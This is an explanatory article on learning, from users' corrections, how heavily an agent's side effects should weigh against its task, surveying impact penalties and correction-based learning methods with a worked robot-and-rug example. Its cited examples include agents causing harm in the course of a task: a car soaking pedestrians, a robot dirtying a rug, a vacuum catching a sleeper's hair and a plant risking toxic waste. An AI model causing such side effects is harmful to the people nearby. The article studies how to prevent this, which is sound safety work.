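# Learning from a user's corrections how much side effects should count against a task

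## What is the trade-off weight, and why learn it from corrections?

In artificial intelligence, a side effect is a change an agent makes to its surroundings that is not part of its task. An agent is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a cleaning robot or a self-driving car. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar give the example of a car meant to keep travel time short. Nothing in the car's model of the world marks splashing pedestrians as undesirable, so it drives through puddles at speed and soaks people nearby. They suspect that many side effects are like this, bad enough to need attention but not bad enough to take the product out of service.

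The car could slow down, but the trip would take longer. People differ in how much extra time they would accept. The trade-off weight *w* is the amount of task reward the user would give up to avoid one unit of side effect. Someone who would wait up to three extra minutes to spare a rug one dirty mark has a *w* of three minutes per mark.

Users rarely tell an agent the value of the trade-off weight *w*. But if they are watching, they do correct the agent by replacing, stopping or altering what it was doing. Each correction is evidence about *w* because it shows which of two behaviours the user prefers.

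### Rewards with more than one part

Much of the work on this problem uses terms from reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives a number, called the reward, after each action. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent may meet. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

Multi-objective reinforcement learning replaces the single reward number with a reward vector, a list with one entry per objective. For a household robot, the first entry might count time and the second might count damage. Lists have no natural order, so the numbers alone don't determine whether ten minutes with eight marks on the rug is better or worse than fourteen minutes with two. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual solution, a utility function that turns the list of totals into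 one number. The simplest is a weighted sum, and using one is called linear scalarisation. This is easy to implement because the problem becomes an ordinary one with a single reward, but it can misrepresent people whose preferences don't fit any weighted sum.

With two objectives a weighted sum has two weights, but only their ratio affects the choice of policy, since doubling both leaves the ranking as it was. So one can fix the weight on the task at 1 and keep a single unknown:

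utility = task reward − *w* × amount of side effect

Whatever the value of *w*, there is no reason to choose a policy if another does better on one objective and no worse on the other. The remaining policies form the Pareto front. Switching from one of these to any other policy can improve one objective only by worsening the other. The weight determines which policy on the front to choose.

### A robot, a box and a rug

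*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) gives the standard illustration. A robot has to push a box to a destination as quickly as possible. Its designers gave it everything it needs for that job but overlooked the rug in its way, so it pushes the box straight across and dirties the rug. The paper adds that the user might well prefer some dirt if going around the rug took ten times as long.

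Suppose the robot has three routes. Route A crosses the middle of the rug, takes 10 minutes and leaves 8 marks. Route B crosses a corner, takes 14 minutes and leaves 2 marks. Route C avoids the rug and takes 24 minutes. A route's penalty is its minutes plus *w* times its marks, and the user's utility is minus that penalty.

| Route | Minutes | Marks | Cost at *w* = 0.5 | Cost at *w* = 1 | Cost at *w* = 6 |
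|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 14 | 18 | 58 |
| B | 14 | 2 | 15 | 16 | 26 |
| C | 24 | 0 | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Route A beats B when 10 + 8*w* is less than 14 + 2*w*, which means *w* is below 2/3. Route B beats C when 14 + 2*w* is less than 24, which means *w* is below 5. So A is best for a user with *w* below 2/3, B for a user between 2/3 and 5, and C for a user above 5. A and C tie at 1.75, but B beats both there. All three routes are on the Pareto front. A fourth route that took 15 minutes and left 5 marks would not be, because B is quicker and leaves fewer marks.

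The best route changes only at the two break-even points. A robot that estimates *w* as 1 when the user's true value is 4 still picks the right route, but one that estimates 0.6 when the true value is 0.7 picks the wrong one. *IncentRL* (2026) gives a smaller example with two actions. One has a task reward of 1 and a preference cost of log 4, and the other has neither. The first is therefore worth 1 − *w* log 4, so as *w* rises past 1/log 4, about 0.72, the best choice switches to the second and the task reward drops abruptly from 1 to 0.

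### Coefficients that designers set by hand

Research on side effects has for years used a number like *w*, usually called λ or β, in impact penalties, which reduce the task reward according to how much the agent has disturbed the world. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the design of such a penalty into three choices: a baseline state for comparison (often what would have happened had the agent done nothing), a measure of deviation from that baseline, and the coefficient that multiplies the deviation.

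*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) introduces a penalty that measures how much harder it has become, on average, to reach the various states of the environment. In one of the paper's examples, an agent crossing a room may break a vase on the shortest path, and in another, an agent has to break eggs to make an omelette. Both acts are irreversible, so a ban on irreversible acts would save the vase but also forbid the omelette. With a penalty, the outcome depends on the coefficient. It should be large enough that the penalty for breaking the vase outweighs the few seconds saved by walking through it, but small enough that the penalty for breaking the eggs doesn't outweigh the reward for the omelette.

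Krakovna and colleagues tried eight coefficients between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty in each test environment. They kept the one with the best average score over the last 100 training episodes. This score represented the designer's true preferences and was hidden from the agent. The method is a fair way to compare penalties at their best in a small simulated grid, but it doesn't help in a living room because it needs a score based on the user's true preferences, which the agent doesn't have.

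Attainable utility preservation measures disturbance differently. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) penalise an action for changing how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals, which may be random. They divide this penalty by a scale, the total the agent could achieve on those goals if it did nothing, and multiply the result by a coefficient *w*, which is 0.67 by default. (The similarity to the 2/3 in the rug example is a coincidence.) In their grids, reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode, after which the agent can achieve nothing on the other goals. The penalty divided by the scale is therefore 1, so reaching the goal is worth 1 − *w*, and the agent never goes there if *w* is above 1.

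Turner and colleagues loosely interpret the coefficient as the designer's belief about how badly the stated reward may miss what was wanted, which differs from a user's willingness to trade minutes for marks. They also prove that a designer who multiplies the task reward by some factor must multiply the coefficient by the same factor to keep the behaviour unchanged. Likewise, if the robot in the rug example counts seconds instead of minutes, the break-even points move from 2/3 and 5 to 40 and 300. A coefficient alone therefore means little outside the set-up it came from. Turner and colleagues ran relative reachability with a coefficient of 0.2, while Saisubramanian and colleagues ran a modified form with 0.8, which they chose because it gave the best trade-off in training.

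Designers could start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. Turner and colleagues suggest that this reduces the risk of deploying an agent that is too careless. Lindner and colleagues are less hopeful, because the range of useful weights can be very narrow and a procedure with a fixed step can jump over it, from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm. In the rug example, a designer who starts at 12 and goes down in steps of 6 sees the agent take route C at 12 and 6 and route A at 0, but never route B.

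Newer work mostly still sets the weight by hand. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) trains agents to change one chosen variable of their environment and leave the rest alone, with a penalty strength of 10 for two of its methods and 2 for the third. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026), which covers language-model agents that make phone calls or run commands, combines a reward for the outcome with a penalty for each forbidden action, and the designers identified those actions by hand. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) is an exception. It argues that attainable utility preservation offers no principled way to choose its coefficient, and it adjusts its own coefficient from observed losses, though the user must still specify a tolerable loss rate.

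### Why the designer is the wrong person to ask

However long a designer spends tuning the trade-off weight, the right value depends on the user. Saisubramanian and colleagues treat tolerance for side effects as specific to the user. In a user study reported in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) found mean tolerance scores of 3.06 and 3.17 out of 5 in two settings, with answers that varied by person and by the severity of the effect. A weight that suits the average respondent will be wrong for people whose tolerance is much higher or lower.

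The right weight also depends on the setting. A robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, a problem that came to light only after the product reached Asia, according to the survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues. The same person may also want route C on an ordinary afternoon but route A when guests are ten minutes away.

People are not good at stating *w* when asked for it directly, which is the obvious alternative to learning it from corrections. *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences* (2021) notes that people may find it hard to come up with weights, and that different methods of asking can produce different weights for the same person. The second problem is more troubling because it suggests that the answers partly reflect the method of asking. Saisubramanian and colleagues likewise call it unrealistic to expect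 people to state exact penalties for actions picked at random.

Choosing between concrete options is easier than naming a weight. In *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021), a study of how to manage an invasive species, an expert only had to compare outcomes, some of which were gambles. Each answer gave an inequality that the expert's weights had to satisfy, and together the inequalities defined a region of possible weights.

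A correction can work the same way. Suppose the user stops the robot on route A and sends it along B. If the user knows roughly what each route involves and prefers the one chosen, then 14 + 2*w* is less than 10 + 8*w*, so *w* is above 2/3. The user hasn't said anything about minutes per mark and may never have thought in those terms. One such correction leaves a wide range of possible weights, and the inference assumes that the user meant to express a preference about the rug. But the correction is evidence about this particular user in this particular room, and it takes them little effort beyond what they were going to do anyway.

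### Which effects, and how much

A user who stops the robot at the edge of the rug may be reacting to one of two mistakes. The robot may not have known that marks on a rug are bad, or it may have expected eight marks and counted them against route A, but given them too little weight by using a *w* of 0.5. The interruption looks the same in both cases, but the two mistakes need different fixes.

In the first case, the robot lacks a penalty function, which is a learned estimate of how bad each action's side effects are. Raising *w* doesn't help, because any weight times a penalty of zero is still zero. In the second case, the penalty function is fine but *w* is wrong. If that robot concludes that it has misunderstood what counts as damage, it may start to avoid carpets in general, including the doormat, which is meant to get dirty.

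Lindner and colleagues describe a case in which no coefficient can help. An AI system runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste, regardless of type. One reaction produces little waste, most of it toxic, while another produces only harmless waste. At a low coefficient the plant risks releasing toxic waste, and at a high one it shuts down. Fixing this has to start with changing what the penalty measures.

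Saisubramanian and colleagues treat the two problems separately. The agent first learns a penalty function from feedback, then minimises that penalty within a slack, the largest loss of task reward it may accept to reduce side effects. The separation is incomplete, though, because the definition of the penalty already includes a parameter for the user's tolerance, which also affects the slack the user chooses.

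The weight *w* and the penalty function are easy to mix up because, in a weighted sum, only the product of *w* and the penalty affects behaviour. If we double every penalty and halve *w*, the agent does exactly what it did before. So *w* has no definite meaning until we fix the unit of side effect, as the rug example does by counting marks. The penalty function then determines how side effects compare with each other, and *w* determines how they compare with the task. In the box-pushing experiments of Saisubramanian and colleagues, for example, the penalty function assigns 10 to a severe side effect and 5 to a mild one.

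### The forms that feedback takes

Users can show an agent what they want in several ways, and researchers have built learning methods around each.

- Physical push: the user takes hold of the robot and moves it, and the robot compares the path it had planned with the one it is now on.
- Stop and replace: the user halts the agent and specifies an acceptable action to take instead.
- Visible displeasure: the agent watches the user's reaction. Vamplew and colleagues describe a system by Harland and colleagues that apologises when it detects displeasure, revises its model of the user and switches to another policy.
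- Comparison: the user sees two or more behaviours and picks the better. *Promptable Behaviors* (2023) predicts the weights for a simulated navigation task from such choices, and also from demonstrations and spoken-style instructions.
- Approval: the agent proposes an action in some situation and the user accepts or rejects it.

These differ in what they require of people. Stopping and replacing requires someone to watch the whole time, which Saisubramanian and colleagues admit may be infeasible in many settings. People can give approval whenever it is convenient, but Saisubramanian and colleagues note that people may struggle to judge a single action because it does not show what the agent is doing overall.

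That difficulty matters more for *w* than for the penalty function. A user who rejects one step onto the rug has made it fairly clear that they don't want dirt on it. But the rejection doesn't show whether they would wait another 14 minutes to keep the rug spotless, unless they knew that route C was the alternative. A user who chooses between A and C can consider the minutes and the marks together.

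## How does a correction become a new weight?

Most robot arms that work next to people don't learn from being pushed. Under impedance control, the most common scheme, the arm gives way like a spring and returns to its planned path once the person lets go. If that path crosses the rug, the user has to keep pushing to keep the robot off it.

In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) argue that people often push a robot because it is doing something wrong, so the push is evidence about what they want. Their update rule is short enough to calculate by hand, and much of the later work on corrections either modifies it or proposes an alternative.

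### From a push to an update

Losey and colleagues model the user's objective, which the robot can't see, as a weighted sum of features minus a penalty for the user's own effort. In their simpler tasks, which have two features, they fix the weight on path length, so the robot has only one number to learn. The rug example has the same form, with a weight of 1 on minutes and only *w* unknown.

The model assumes the user is noisily rational, meaning that better pushes are exponentially more likely than worse ones but any push is possible. Formally, the robot faces a partially observable Markov decision process, a planning problem in which part of the state (here the weights) is hidden. Solving this exactly takes far too long for a robot that has to respond while someone is holding its arm, so Losey and colleagues simplify the problem in three ways. The robot plans as if it were about to find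 out the true weights, so it never acts just to learn more about them. It keeps one best estimate of the weights instead of a probability for every possible value. It also compares whole paths rather than single movements.

A push, though, is a force at one moment, while the weights apply to paths. To get from one to the other, the robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push. The start and end stay where they were, the point where the user pushed moves, and the neighbouring points follow smoothly. The result is the intended path, the robot's guess at what the user would have liked it to do. The probability of an intended path is proportional to

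exp(reward of intended path − λ × squared distance between intended and planned paths)

where λ reflects how much the user dislikes effort. To get an actual probability, the robot would have to divide this by its total over every path the user could have wanted, which is too much to compute. Laplace's method approximates such a total from the shape of the expression around a single point. Losey and colleagues use the robot's planned path as that point, and the division then amounts to subtracting the planned path's reward:

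P(intended path) ≈ exp(reward of intended path − reward of planned path − λ × squared distance)

Suppose the planned path was route A and the intended path is route B. The difference in reward is (10 + 8*w*) − (14 + 2*w*), or 6*w* − 4. The effort term doesn't contain *w*, so it has no effect on the estimate. Losey and colleagues also assume a bell-shaped prior around the robot's initial estimate, which keeps the new one from straying far. If the prior has variance η, the most probable *w* is the one that maximises

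6*w* − 4 − (*w* − old *w*)² / 2η

Setting the slope to zero gives *w* = old *w* + 6η. Later corrections add on in the same way, so the general rule is

new *w* = old *w* + η × (marks on the planned route − marks on the corrected route)

and η is the step size. With several unknown weights, each one changes in proportion to how much the correction changed that feature's total.

The four extra minutes have dropped out because they don't multiply *w*, and this loses information. A user who accepts 4 extra minutes to remove 6 marks has shown that *w* is above 2/3, and one who accepts 40 has shown that it is above 6.67, but the rule moves *w* by the same amount for both. The approximation also makes the best estimate infinite on the evidence alone, because exp(6*w* − 4) grows without limit as *w* rises. Only the prior keeps the estimate finite, so the size of the update depends on a number that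 somebody has to pick.

### Step sizes on the rug

Say the robot starts at *w* = 0.5 and plans route A. The user wants route B and corrects the robot to B whenever it plans any other route.

| Step size | *w* after the first correction | Next route | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.62 | A | A second correction gives 0.74 and route B |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | B | No further corrections |
| 1 | 6.5 | C | A correction back to B gives 4.5 and route B |
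| 3 | 18.5 | C | Three corrections bring *w* back to 0.5 and route A |

The smallest step leaves *w* just under the break-even point of 2/3, so the user has to make the same correction again. A step of 1 raises *w* too far, and the robot plans to go all the way around the rug. Sending it back to B adds 2 marks, so *w* falls by 2. With a step of 3, *w* never settles. The first correction raises it to 18.5, the next three lower it to 12.5, 6.5 and 0.5, and the cycle starts again without the robot ever choosing route B.

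Each update moves *w* in the right direction, though the step can be the wrong size. The robot plans A only if A is at least as good as B at its current *w*. If the user prefers B, their own *w* must be higher, because only a higher *w* could reverse the comparison. The same argument works for any user whose preferences fit a single weight and who corrects to something they really prefer.

Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, derive a condition for this by treating the estimate as a moving system that should come to rest at the true value. With one weight, an update in the right direction brings the estimate closer to the true value only if the update is less than twice the current error. For a user whose true *w* is 4, the initial error is 3.5, so a jump of 6 reduces the error to 2.5. The route's penalty by that user's standards falls from 42 to 24, although B's penalty would be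 lower still, at 22. For a user whose true *w* is 1, the same jump raises the error from 0.5 to 5.5. The robot can't check the condition directly because it doesn't have the true *w* needed to compute the error.

### The preference perceptron

The same rule had already appeared in work on search engines and recommendations. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) call it the preference perceptron in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, and *Online Learning with Preference Feedback* (2011) gives the same algorithm. In coactive learning, a system presents something, such as a ranked list of pages, and the user responds with something a little better, though not necessarily the best possible. The system then adds the difference in features to its weights. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) applied the method to robots. Losey and colleagues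 show that their rule matches it when the intended path is the planned path with one corrected point.

Shivaswamy and Joachims used records of 16 students searching the web to check whether ordinary behaviour provides usable corrections. They moved the results each student had clicked to the top of the list. According to human assessors' rankings, the new list was better than the original for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%.

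They also prove a guarantee. Suppose each correction closes at least a fraction κ of the gap in utility between what the system presented and the best it could have presented. The average regret over *T* rounds is then at most

2*RL* / (κ√*T*)

where *R* limits the size of the feature totals and *L* is the length of the true weight vector. Four times as many rounds halve this limit. If some corrections fall short of the assumed improvement, an extra term adds up the shortfalls. No algorithm can beat the 1/√*T* rate in general.

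The proof compares the length of the learned weight vector to its dot product with the true weights, which measures how well the two agree. The system always presents whatever it currently rates highest, so each update adds only a limited amount to the vector's squared length, and the length grows no faster than √*T*. Each correction raises the dot product by exactly the utility the correction gained. The dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the total gain from corrections can't grow faster than √*T* either. If users gain less and less by correcting the system, it must be presenting things that are close to the best.

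The guarantee covers regret but does not ensure that the estimate reaches the true weight. For example, a user who wants route B stops making corrections as soon as the estimate falls between 2/3 and 5.

The guarantee also assumes that the system learns every weight from zero, including the weight on time. The step size then makes no difference, because it scales all the weights equally. If we fix the weight on minutes at 1, the step size does matter, which is why a step of 3 can make the learned weight cycle without settling. One remedy is to shrink the step with each correction. Shivaswamy and Joachims use a step proportional to 1/√*t* in a variant for convex losses, where *t* is the round number. In the rug example, a step that starts at 3 and shrinks this way reaches *w* = 2.66 at the sixth correction, and the system chooses route B. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) derives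 the coactive rule itself as a gradient step on a convex loss, with the same worst-case rate.

### Keeping several weights in play

A robot can avoid choosing a step size if it keeps a probability for each of several candidate weights. Suppose it is following route A by a factory setting and considers 0.5, 2, 4 and 8 equally likely values of *w*. The user corrects it to B. If the user was choosing between these two routes, the probability of the correction is

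P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(6*w* − 4)))

where β is the rationality parameter, a measure of how reliably the user picks the better option. With β = 1, this is 0.27 for *w* = 0.5 and almost exactly 1 for the other three. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the corresponding number and rescales the results to add up to 1.

| Candidate *w* | Before any correction | After A to B | After a further correction from C to B |
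|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.001 |

The first correction makes 0.5 unlikely but doesn't separate the other three weights, since users with any of them would prefer B to A. The perceptron-style rule returns a single weight, 1.1 or 6.5 depending on the step size, and doesn't show how many other values would fit equally well. Only a correction in the other direction, from C back to B, rules out 8.

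The new probabilities depend on β and on which options the robot assumes the user was choosing between. With β = 0.1, which describes a much noisier user, the probabilities after the first correction are 0.16, 0.23, 0.29 and 0.33, so even a *w* of 0.5 remains plausible. If the robot assumes that the user considered all three routes before picking B, the first correction alone gives almost exactly the last column of the table, because a user with a *w* of 8 would have chosen C. The designer has to decide which options to assume, and that decision can affect the result as much as the correction itself.

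Losey and colleagues tested how much worse their shortcuts perform than a Bayesian learner. In a simulated task, a robot carried a cup that the user wanted closer to the table, and the Bayesian learner considered only two candidate weights, 0 and 1. The Bayesian method learned faster and ended with less regret. When the simulated user behaved as the model assumes, the normalised regret was 0.55 for the Bayesian learner and 0.62 for the simple rule. They call this difference negligible compared with the gap between either method and impedance control.

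They prefer the simple rule because the Bayesian calculation requires too much computation when there are many continuous weights. This is hardly a problem with a single trade-off weight and a handful of known routes, since the robot can evaluate the formula above for four values of *w* or four hundred.

### When a push changes more than the user meant

Real pushes are imprecise. Suppose the robot also tracks its distance from a floor lamp, and the user accidentally moves it closer to the lamp while pushing it off the middle of the rug. The rule described so far, which Losey and colleagues call all-at-once learning, raises *w* but also lowers the weight on staying clear of the lamp. The user then has to undo that unintended change.

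One-at-a-time learning assumes that each correction is about a single feature. The robot scales the features to make them comparable, then updates only the weight of the feature that the correction changed most. The user can still adjust another feature a moment later. Ideally, the robot would work out how its best path changes as each weight changes, and update the weight whose effect most resembles the correction. That is hard to do in real time, so Losey and colleagues assume that each weight mainly affects its own feature.

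Losey and colleagues first compared the two rules in simulation. The simulated user wanted a cup carried closer to the table and didn't care how close it came to their body. The rules performed identically when the user corrected perfectly. But when the user's corrections were noisy and tended to pull the robot towards them by accident, the user had to correct it during 5.24 timesteps on average with all-at-once learning and 3.56 with one-at-a-time learning. Most of the extra correction was needed to undo what the robot had mistakenly learned about distance from the body.

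### Two studies with a robot arm

In the first of two studies with real people, ten participants each used a robot arm that learned from pushes and the same arm under impedance control. The arm carried a cup and made one mistake per task: it tilted the cup, held it too high above the table, or passed over a laptop. Only one weight was wrong each time, so the all-at-once and one-at-a-time rules were the same. Before they began, participants saw the path they were to teach. They attempted each task twice with each method.

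When the robot learned from corrections, participants pushed with less force and for less time, and the robot's path was closer to the target (p < 0.0001 for all three). On seven-point scales, participants gave the learning robot an average of 5.10 for understanding what they wanted, compared with 1.70 for impedance control, and 4.80 for working with them, compared with 1.80.

Participants did not find the learning robot more predictable. They rated how easy it was to anticipate the robot's response at 4.70 for the learning robot and 4.90 for the impedance robot, which is not a significant difference. One participant remarked that after a hard enough push the robot seemed to "fall into another mode". Similarly, in the rug example, the whole route changes when the estimate crosses a break-even point.

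Impedance control is an easy baseline to beat, because an arm using it repeats its mistake however often someone corrects it. The study does show that people with no experience of this robot can convey a given objective by pushing the arm. Because the researchers chose that objective, the study can't show whether the robot finds a person's own trade-off.

The second study compared the two learning rules, with twelve participants and a robot that weighed path length, the cup's height above the table and the cup's angle. Only the weight on height was wrong in one task, while the weights on both height and angle were wrong in the other. The researchers told participants how each rule worked but not how to teach the robot.

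When both weights were wrong, one-at-a-time learning was clearly better. Its final weights were closer to the target, the path planned from them had less regret, and the cup's height and angle were both closer to their correct values. When only the height was wrong, the results were mixed. One-at-a-time learning protected the angle, which was already right, but got the height significantly more wrong than all-at-once learning did (p < 0.001). The two methods did not differ significantly in how closely their final weights matched the target overall.

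One-at-a-time learning produced fewer updates in the wrong direction in both tasks. Yet the choice of rule had no significant overall effect on the regret of the path the robot followed during the task, or on how long or how hard people pushed. Participants thought that with one-at-a-time learning the robot interpreted their corrections better and they had less to undo, though knowing which rule they were using may have influenced this. They did not rate themselves more successful at teaching with it, or find mistakes easier to undo.

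Losey and colleagues suggest that one-at-a-time learning helps more as the teaching task gets harder. But when a robot's only mistake is giving rug marks too little weight, learning *w* resembles the first task, where one-at-a-time learning did worse on the weight that needed fixing. This may be because a clumsy push sometimes changes another feature more than the intended one, so the weight that needs to change stays the same.

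### Corrections that only make sense together

Both rules treat each correction as a separate event, which can mislead the robot when the user needs several pushes to fix one problem. Suppose the user first has to push the robot along the edge of the rug to get it to the corner, on a path that would leave 10 marks instead of 8. With a step of 0.1, a robot that learns from this push alone lowers *w* from 0.5 to 0.3, the opposite of what the user wanted.

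*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) studies a case where this is unavoidable. Two robot arms carry a bag of groceries towards the wrong place, and the user can move only one arm at a time. The first push stretches or squeezes the bag, and the second restores its shape. A robot that interprets each push separately concludes from the first that the user doesn't mind damage to the bag.

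Their method scores the whole sequence of pushes. The score adds up the rewards of the paths that result from each push, counting earlier ones less, and subtracts the user's total effort. For each candidate set of weights, the robot compares the user's score with the best score that any sequence of the same length could have achieved. If the user could have scored much higher under those weights, they are probably not the user's weights. Finding the best possible score is slow, so the robot does it in advance for each candidate and only has to score the user's pushes during the task.

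Nine people corrected the two arms, and the robot had to identify the right objective among three candidates. It succeeded 82% of the time when it learned from sequences and 53% when it compared only the final path with the original. When it treated the corrections as independent, it succeeded 31% of the time, about the same as guessing. In an online study with 15 participants, learning from the final path did about as well as learning from sequences when participants corrected one simulated robot, but much worse when they corrected two.

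These results probably matter less for the rug than for the groceries, because one push is often enough to move a single robot to another route. But they do show that a robot should be slow to lower *w* after a push that may be the first of several.

### What later learners improved

StROL, the method of Mehta and colleagues, addresses unstable steps by adding a second term, produced by a neural network, to the original update. Before the robot meets any real users, the designer simulates many of them, drawing their weights from a prior and adding noise to their pushes. The designer then trains the network so that as many of these pushes as possible move the estimate closer to the simulated user's true weights. The extra term can never be larger than the original update, so a real user can still overrule it.

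Mehta and colleagues tested StROL in a driving simulation and with a simulated robot arm. When the simulated users resembled those in training, StROL beat the plain rule, one-at-a-time learning and a method that ignores corrections it can't explain. When the prior was wrong, it did about as well as the others. Twelve people then taught a real arm three tasks, one of which lay outside the prior. Averaged over the tasks, StROL required less correction time and ended with lower regret than one-at-a-time learning or the method that ignores unexplained corrections. That study didn't include the plain rule.

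The designer has to supply both the prior and the model of how users push. Mehta and colleagues found that StROL still beat the other methods with an accurate prior and an inaccurate model, or with an accurate model and no prior. But a misleading prior is a risk. If a designer expects users either to ignore the rug or to protect it at any cost, the extra term will tend to shift the learned weight towards one of those extremes, even for the user who wants route B. Mehta and colleagues recommend a smaller extra term when the designer has no reliable prior.

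A second line of work drops the weighted sum. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) train neural networks to score paths directly. From a correction, the networks learn to rate the user's corrected path above the robot's original path and above slightly distorted copies of the corrected one. The same training also uses full demonstrations and rankings. Fifteen people each taught a robot arm one of three tasks, giving six inputs per method. The combined approach had less regret than two of the three alternatives on every task, but it clearly beat the third on only one task.

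Mehta and Losey also gave simulated users 20 inputs to teach a real robot arm, sometimes with all the relevant features available to the robot and sometimes with one or more missing. The neural networks mostly did better than coactive learning when features were missing. When every feature was available, they matched coactive learning on two tasks and did worse on the third. So if the robot already counts marks and minutes, there is little reason to replace the weighted sum with something more flexible.

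Researchers have also begun to use information about when people step in. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, analysed 3,585 corrections from 120 people supervising a robot arm that put blocks into holes. They predicted when people would intervene from seven features of the robot's motion, such as whether it was heading for the goal and whether it moved consistently. These features predicted interventions better than a model based only on path efficiency, the usual noisily rational assumption. At the start of a correction, timing also helped the robot infer where the user was taking it, except when the data included interventions at the very end of the movement. Timing did not improve the inference once the correction was complete.

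In the rug example, this suggests caution about what Losey and colleagues assume about the person making corrections. Someone may stop the robot because it is moving oddly, not because they think marks on the rug matter more than time. However, the comparison was narrow because the rival efficiency model considered only path length.

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections from the same data to build comparisons from before and after each interruption. They assumed that the corrected path was better than the one it replaced, and that each moment before the interruption was slightly worse than the last, because the user was presumably getting less happy until they stepped in. The comparisons from after the interruption worked particularly well for inferring the user's goal, and those from before it were best for predicting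 when a correction would come. Combining them worked well for both, even for people whose corrections weren't in the training data.

On one measure of error in inferring the goal, weighted sums of features scored 1.57, while a small neural network scored 0.07. But the task was to work out where a block should go, which is a different problem from weighing time against damage. Nobody has yet used the learned values to control a robot.

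In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) let the user move the objects instead of the robot. The robot's path stays fixed in a virtual scene, so the edit can't accidentally change its speed, posture or path length. In a test with a laptop next to a cup, none of their models learned from corrections that moved the robot that only the laptop mattered, but one did when the edits moved the laptop. The researchers generated all the edits themselves and haven't yet studied how users would make them.

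Ngui and colleagues also point out that an edit can show how much a preference is worth if the user stops exactly where the robot's behaviour becomes acceptable. For example, the user might slide the rug aside until route A is just acceptable to them. If the route then leaves 3 marks, and the alternative is a clean route that takes 14 minutes longer, then 3*w* equals 14 and *w* is about 4.7. This edit would give the value of *w*, whereas an ordinary correction only shows that *w* is above or below some value. They leave recovering weights from such edits to future work.

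## How precisely can corrections fix the weight?

A user who moves the robot from route A to route B shows that their *w* is above 2/3. If the robot later sets off along route C and the user brings it back to B, their *w* must also be below 5. Any value between those limits fits both corrections. Repeating the same corrections would not narrow the interval, because they would give the same two inequalities each time.

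### Narrowing the interval

The interval is wide partly because the robot has only three routes. In *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*, Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020) study robots that can adjust their motion by any amount. Their method uses only the direction of the user's correction, such as "go left", and not how far or how hard the user pushes.

The robot plans the best path for its current estimate of the weights, so if the estimate were right, no small change would improve the path. If the robot can pass at any distance from the middle of the rug, a nudge outwards therefore shows that *w* is higher than the estimate, and a nudge inwards shows that it is lower. After each correction, the robot discards the possible weights on the wrong side of its current estimate.

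The next estimate should be near the centre of the remaining set, so that a correction in either direction removes a good share of it. Jin and colleagues use the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the set. With a single weight, this is the midpoint of an interval, and each correction halves the interval. Say the robot starts with the range 0 to 10 and the user's *w* is 4. The robot's estimates are 5, 2.5, 3.75 and 4.375, and after four corrections the interval is 3.75 to 4.375. Ten corrections would narrow it to a width of about 0.01.

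Progress is slower with more weights. For a simulated pendulum with four unknown weights, each between 0 and 5, Jin and colleagues calculate that 55 corrections are enough to reach their stopping point. Few people would make that many, but they may not need to, because in a user study and a test with a flying robot, the motion settled before the weights did.

The wrong weights can even produce good behaviour. Jin and colleagues ran the additive rule, which Losey and colleagues also use, on the same pendulum with simulated corrections of different sizes. With medium-sized corrections, the weights converged to values other than the true ones, but the pendulum still moved as desired and the regret fell to zero, so someone watching it would have nothing left to correct.

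Cutting also has a serious weakness, because the robot never gets back the weights it discards. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, prove that one false answer removes the true weights for good. To avoid this, they collect answers in batches and assume that up to a certain share of each batch may be wrong, so the robot keeps any weight that agrees with enough of the answers.

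Suppose a user whose *w* is 4 gives four answers, which imply that *w* is above 2, above 3, below 6 and below 3.5. The last is a mistake. A robot that trusts all four answers concludes that *w* is between 3 and 3.5. A robot that allows for one mistake concludes that *w* is between 2 and 6, a range that includes the true value but is eight times as wide. Somebody has to choose how many mistakes to allow for, and if the user makes more than that, the robot can still rule out the true weight. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) describes a different safeguard, a cutting method that can detect when learning has failed because its assumptions about the user don't hold.

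### When the remaining ambiguity matters

On the original rug, the robot only needs to know that *w* is between 2/3 and 5, because route B is best throughout that range. On a second rug, it might need to know more. Suppose the robot can cross that rug in 10 minutes and leave 5 marks, or go around it in 20 minutes and leave none. The two routes are equally good when *w* is 2. Users with a *w* of 1 and a *w* of 4 both wanted route B on the original rug, but here the first wants the robot to cross and the second wants it to go around. On a third rug, where avoiding a single mark takes 12 extra minutes, the two users agree again, because both would accept the mark.

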